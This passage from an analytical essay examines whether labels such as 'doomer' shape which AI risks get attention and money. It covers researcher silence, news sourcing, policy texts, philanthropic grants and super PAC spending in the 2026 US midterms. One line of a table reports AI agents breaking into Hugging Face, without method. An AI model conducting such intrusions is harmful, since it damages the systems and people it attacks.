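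Yet officials may be harder to sway than the public. Many know the subject, can call an expert and hear political insults every day. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after months of talk about doomers, but he still wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe. The experiments do not show which tendency is stronger, because their participants were students and ordinary internet users. The answer matters because, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, most people rank AI well below war, unemployment and climate change as a problem, and elites and institutions mostly decide issues that get little public attention.

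### Silence without persuasion

An anti-progress label might make listeners believe a warning less. It might also keep people who share the worry quiet because they don't want to be labeled themselves. The second effect can occur without the first, and experiments on listeners cannot detect it.

Dentith and colleagues make this distinction in their criticism of Wood, and it is a stronger argument than their survey. Wood had already suggested that the label may hurt conspiracy theorists more than their theories, and that people might reject a theory more readily in front of others than in an anonymous survey. *Conspiracy Theories and Online Dating* describes research in which people formed worse impressions of politicians, scientists and health professionals who shared conspiracy theories than of those who refuted them, so a scientist who expects that reaction has a reason to stay silent.

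People behave as if the label "conspiracy theory" could harm them. *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* (Wood and Douglas, 2015) found that commenters rarely applied it to their own beliefs and often objected when others did. In experiments by Anthony Lantian and colleagues, summarised by Douglas and colleagues, French internet users wrote a text either defending or attacking conspiracy theories about the 2015 shooting at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Those who defended the theories were more afraid of social exclusion. But both groups read the words "conspiracy theories", so the fear may come from holding an unpopular view rather than from the label.

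Accepting the label does not seem to weaken the belief. In the second of two studies in *Call it a conspiracy* (Prims, 2024), people who read a definition of "conspiracy theory" became better at recognising that some of their own beliefs fitted it, but they went on believing them. Someone worried about AI might similarly agree that they are a doomer by the usual definition and remain just as worried, but stop mentioning it at work.

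If a label makes worried researchers keep quiet, it could mislead outsiders who have never heard it, even without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers at a company think its next model is dangerous and 40 do not. If 40 of the worried researchers keep quiet to protect their reputations, outsiders hear from 20 who are worried and 40 who are not. They would conclude that two thirds of the experts see no danger, when 60% of them do.

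Nobody has shown that the label "doomer" silences AI researchers. Plenty of people warn about AI risk in public, including Amodei, who kept doing so after complaining about the word, and a researcher may also keep quiet because she is unsure, busy or afraid of her employer. To measure the effect, someone could have half of a group of researchers read a news story that calls worried scientists doomers, then ask the whole group for their views anonymously, and finally ask whether they would sign their names to them. If the label silences people, fewer in the half that read the story would agree to sign, even if both halves gave the same anonymous answers.

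## Which AI risks get attention and money

The experiments could not show whether an anti-progress label influences the editors, officials and funders who decide whom to listen to. If it does, the label could change which AI risks get attention and money without changing what the public believes.

A journalist looking for a comment might pass over a researcher known as a doomer, because readers may not take her seriously. Committee staff find witnesses partly by reading the news, so they don't find her. A foundation's board sees that newspapers and committees ignore her subject, and rejects her proposal because it fears embarrassment. She renames her work "reliability" or "security" to get funding elsewhere.

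Small effects could compound. In an invented example, if the label lowered her chances with the editor, the committee and the foundation by 10% each, her chance of succeeding with all three would fall by 27% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73).

An anti-progress label could also bring a concern more attention and money. Editors like conflict, so a frightening speaker may get more airtime than a careful statistician, and an attack may attract donors who dislike the attacker. Researchers may also avoid a subject without fearing a particular label. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that staying out of the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics can protect an institution's funding from political polarisation.

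### From manifestos to laws

In *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper, Oldenburg and Papyshev examined how stories about AI risk limit what governments consider. They compared one text from each of three groups: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR. For each text, they looked at the future it describes, who gains and loses, the role of science, and how much people can still change.

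Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the writers' remedy. MIRI's remedy is an international "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is resistance by the communities that AI affects. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such certainty makes other policies look pointless. They see the same certainty in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and in President Biden's 2023 order, which singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

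The resemblance does not show that the texts influenced the laws. MIRI's text dates from 2025, after both the AI Act and Biden's order, although its ideas are older. Legislators may also choose a numerical threshold because it is easy to enforce, whatever they think about the future. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know whether these ideas reach officials through lobbying, the media or some other route, and recommend interviews to find out. They also describe Britain's AI Security Institute as working on both catastrophic risks and present harms, which suggests that governments can consider more than one story.

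### Who gets quoted and invited

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute, examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products and announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Elon Musk appeared in about 12% of the articles, two years after he won the Luddite Award. The award evidently did not keep him out of the news, but he is a famous billionaire, and such a label could affect an unknown researcher differently. The study predates ChatGPT, so the mix of sources may have changed.

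People worried about AI catastrophe easily got invitations to speak in Washington in 2023. A Senate subcommittee heard from Amodei, Russell and Bengio on 25 July. That autumn, Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI for senators. Technology executives got most of the publicity at the first forum. Only one of the nine was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

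Britain's AI Safety Summit that November had a narrower guest list. More than 100 unions, charities and experts complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The organisers had defined the subject as the most advanced models, so they could leave these groups out without calling them Luddites.

The AI concerns that got official attention changed several times, usually after an event that explains the change at least as well as any anti-progress label does.

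| Period | Concerns that gained attention | Events at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | Biased software and facial recognition | Researchers measured error rates, and Americans protested against police violence |
| 2023 | Extinction, loss of control and biological weapons | OpenAI released GPT-4, and prominent scientists gave warnings |
| 2025 | Competition with China and national security, while bias and misinformation lost ground | Trump took office |
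| 2026 | Cyberattacks by AI agents, electricity bills and jobs | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and companies built data centres |

By November 2026 many voters were paying attention too. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that this opposition helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it cannot separate voters concerned about extinction from those concerned about their electricity bills.

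### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest known funder of AI safety. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety work reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

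Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute to get leading mathematicians working on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with the founder, Jacob Tsimerman.

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for spending faster. AI has advanced so quickly that its staff think systems capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, and they want research groups to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. They say a shortage of staff is the main limit on further growth. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same shortage. It forecasts that about $1 billion of the 2026 AI grants will come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

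Money for AI ethics and related work comes from more donors but is harder to count. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025), ten foundations launched Humanity AI on 14 October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the initiative's priorities as democracy, education, culture, labour and security.

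The coalition made its first joint grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each, including DAIR and the AI Now Institute. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project that will host discussions in libraries where people talk about how their communities should use AI. The remaining $10 million was for a later open competition.

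Humanity AI's promised $500 million comes to $100 million a year if spread evenly, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The true ratio could be lower, because much of the $500 million will go through the foundations' own programmes, such as the $10 million of "aligned" grants in MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, and some of those grants might have happened anyway. Some of the money is also for schools and the arts. The ratio could be higher, because Coefficient Giving counts the full value of grants that last several years. Both camps also have other funders.

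According to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the foundation completed a $50 million fund for non-profits and promised another $50 million for 2026. The first wave gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations. The fund's purpose resembles Humanity AI's, but because the foundation is linked to OpenAI, counting this money as support for the AI ethics camp would overstate the funding available to the company's critics.

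Humanity AI does not mention extinction or loss of control in its priorities. Its examples under "security" are driverless cars and automated decisions about loans. Its members' public statements are consistent with three explanations. They may have feared looking like doomers, they may care more about other problems, or they may have left catastrophic risk to a funder that was already spending heavily on it.

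Government institutes have smaller budgets. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute in 2023, which was receiving about £66 million a year by 2025. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. Coefficient Giving's commitments in August 2026 were worth roughly four times the British institute's annual budget.

### Election spending

Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light rules and a federal law that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

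Leading the Future declared $50.3 million in receipts for August to December 2025 in its first full report to the Federal Election Commission. By the end of March 2026, it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Four people supplied 99% of that total. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million.

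Money from the AI industry also supports the other side. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the Public First network, though Sledge (2026) says in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the use of its money on elections. Transformer reports that the network's bipartisan super PAC had raised $4.9 million by the end of September, nearly two thirds of it from Anthropic employees. Amodei gave $1 million.

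Gage counts $72.3 million in direct spending for or against candidates by 6 November. Leading the Future's network spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Some of those groups were funded partly by teachers' unions and Democratic donors and campaigned against the industry's political power. Gage found no super PAC money from the AI ethics camp.

Other totals differ because people count different groups. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports $79 million, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White. *Election 2026* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, counts 17 committees that had raised more than $237 million by June. The $79 million is less than half of the $170 million that the cryptocurrency industry spent on the same elections (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

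The official filings also leave out a lot. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, about $65 million more than its own committee had reported. Some of the difference may be at Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors, as White's newsletter Citation Needed points out. Public First Action does not have to name its donors either.

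Adding up the committees' receipts can also count the same money twice. The Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, but about $19.5 million of that came from other parts of the Public First network, according to Transformer.

| Money | Latest figure | What makes it hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Commitments can cover several years |
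| Humanity AI | About $100 million a year on average | It includes schools and the arts, and perhaps grants already planned |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | $50 million promised for 2026 | A foundation linked to an AI company pays for it |
| British AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year in 2025 | It is public money, and the figure is older |
| Super PACs for stricter AI rules | $44.4 million by 6 November 2026 | It leaves out the non-profits' other campaigning |
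| Super PACs against stricter AI rules | $27.9 million by 6 November 2026 | It leaves out the non-profits' other campaigning |

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive contest over AI was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an early advertisement against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The advertisement made the argument behind "decel" without using the insult. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him.

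Bores lost, but that is weak evidence that the message worked. His side had more money, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI rules and had campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future then kept mostly to safe seats, and lost all three close races it entered. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and quotes a campaigner who thinks the companies underestimated public anger about data centres and automation.

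In 2024, supporters of Scott Wiener's bill were called doomers. Wiener later won a seat in Congress with Public First's support, but San Francisco was going to elect a Democrat anyway, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats nationally. Gage warns that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the money from the swing towards the party.

### Grants that funders withdrew

Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments grew about sixfold while the word "doomer" was spreading from social media to the White House. Its grants support many of the people who get called doomers, so if the label drove away funders, the effect should be visible there. The commitments might have grown faster without the label, but Coefficient Giving reports more good projects than its staff can handle, so a shortage of willing funders was not the main constraint.

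There is some evidence that reputation matters to this donor. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several smaller causes through Open Philanthropy, reportedly including research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Moskovitz later indicated in an online discussion that public relations was only part of the reason, and that controversial grants also took up time and energy. The example supports the idea that funders avoid embarrassing subjects. However, the main AI safety programme kept growing, and the decision can be explained without an anti-progress label.

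The biggest sudden loss of funding came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud, along with its charitable Future Fund. The fund had committed about $160 million that year to causes including AI safety. The loss had nothing to do with labels. The scandal also damaged effective altruism's reputation, so people who later distanced themselves from the movement may have done so more because of FTX than because of AI.

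A clearer case of a label affecting funding comes from outside the debate over technological progress. In an October 2024 report, Senator Ted Cruz's staff, who had searched partly by keyword, alleged that more than 3,400 National Science Foundation grants promoted diversity politics or "neo-Marxist" ideas. Cruz published the list of grants in February 2025. In April 2025, under Trump, the foundation said it would end grants on diversity and misinformation that did not fit its priorities, and it soon cancelled more than a thousand grants. Some of the cancelled grants supported research close to the AI ethics camp's concerns.

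Here officials announced the category and then cancelled grants within it, which is much stronger evidence than two trends moving together. But the new administration had promised to end such programmes anyway, so Cruz's list may only have made them easier to find. His accusation was also about politics, so even a researcher who was enthusiastic about technology could have lost a grant.

In March 2025 *WIRED* reported that the agency in charge of the American AI institute had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers, and had added a priority of reducing "ideological bias". This gave researchers who wanted to keep working with the institute a reason to describe the same research differently. The number of papers or grants called "AI safety" could therefore fall because of new titles as well as less research.

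### Attacks that brought in donors

Public First Action said on 30 June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days. Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against super PACs that had attacked supporters of AI regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Bores lost his primary during those ten days. None of the surge came from Anthropic itself, which had given nothing since its first $20 million.

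The timing fits the organisers' explanation, but they had an interest in telling donors that attacks were backfiring. The group does not have to disclose its donors, and one or two rich ones could account for the whole sum. Any backlash was also against millions of dollars in advertising, not against a label.

The AI ethics camp has a similar case. A year after Gebru's departure from Google, she launched DAIR with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. Her treatment by Google made her much better known and gave funders a reason to want research independent of the industry. But her work was already influential, so it is impossible to say how much the dispute contributed to the funding.

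### Donors, profits and events

A few wealthy donors influence which AI risks get attention and money more than any label does. Good Ventures was expected to provide about $1 billion for AI grants in 2026, and four people supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's early money. With so few major donors, one of them changing their mind can affect funding more than a shift in a whole field's reputation.

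Cause and effect are hard to separate when the same person uses anti-progress labels and funds opposition to AI regulation. Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the enemies in his 2023 manifesto and later gave $25 million to oppose AI regulation. His language may not have led to the donation, since both could follow from his beliefs and his investments in AI companies.

The AI industry's commercial success brings money to both sides. Leading the Future's donors, who fund lobbying against regulation, could lose money if strict rules slowed the industry. The rapid growth of AI companies has also made some safety-minded employees rich enough to give hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Coefficient Giving cites those companies' revenue as a reason for thinking that powerful AI may come soon, and is spending more on safety as a result.

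Politicians may instead be silent because they fear campaign money. White argues that the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress comes largely from members' fear of its spending. The industry's largest campaign-spending network backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive races. Its high overall success rate could therefore frighten legislators more than it should.

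All of this evidence comes from people and organisations prominent enough to attract reporters or large enough to file public accounts. An unknown researcher whose proposal fails because one reviewer calls her a doomer would not appear in these totals. Measuring how often that happens would require funders to let someone compare the reviews of rejected and successful proposals, including the private comments.
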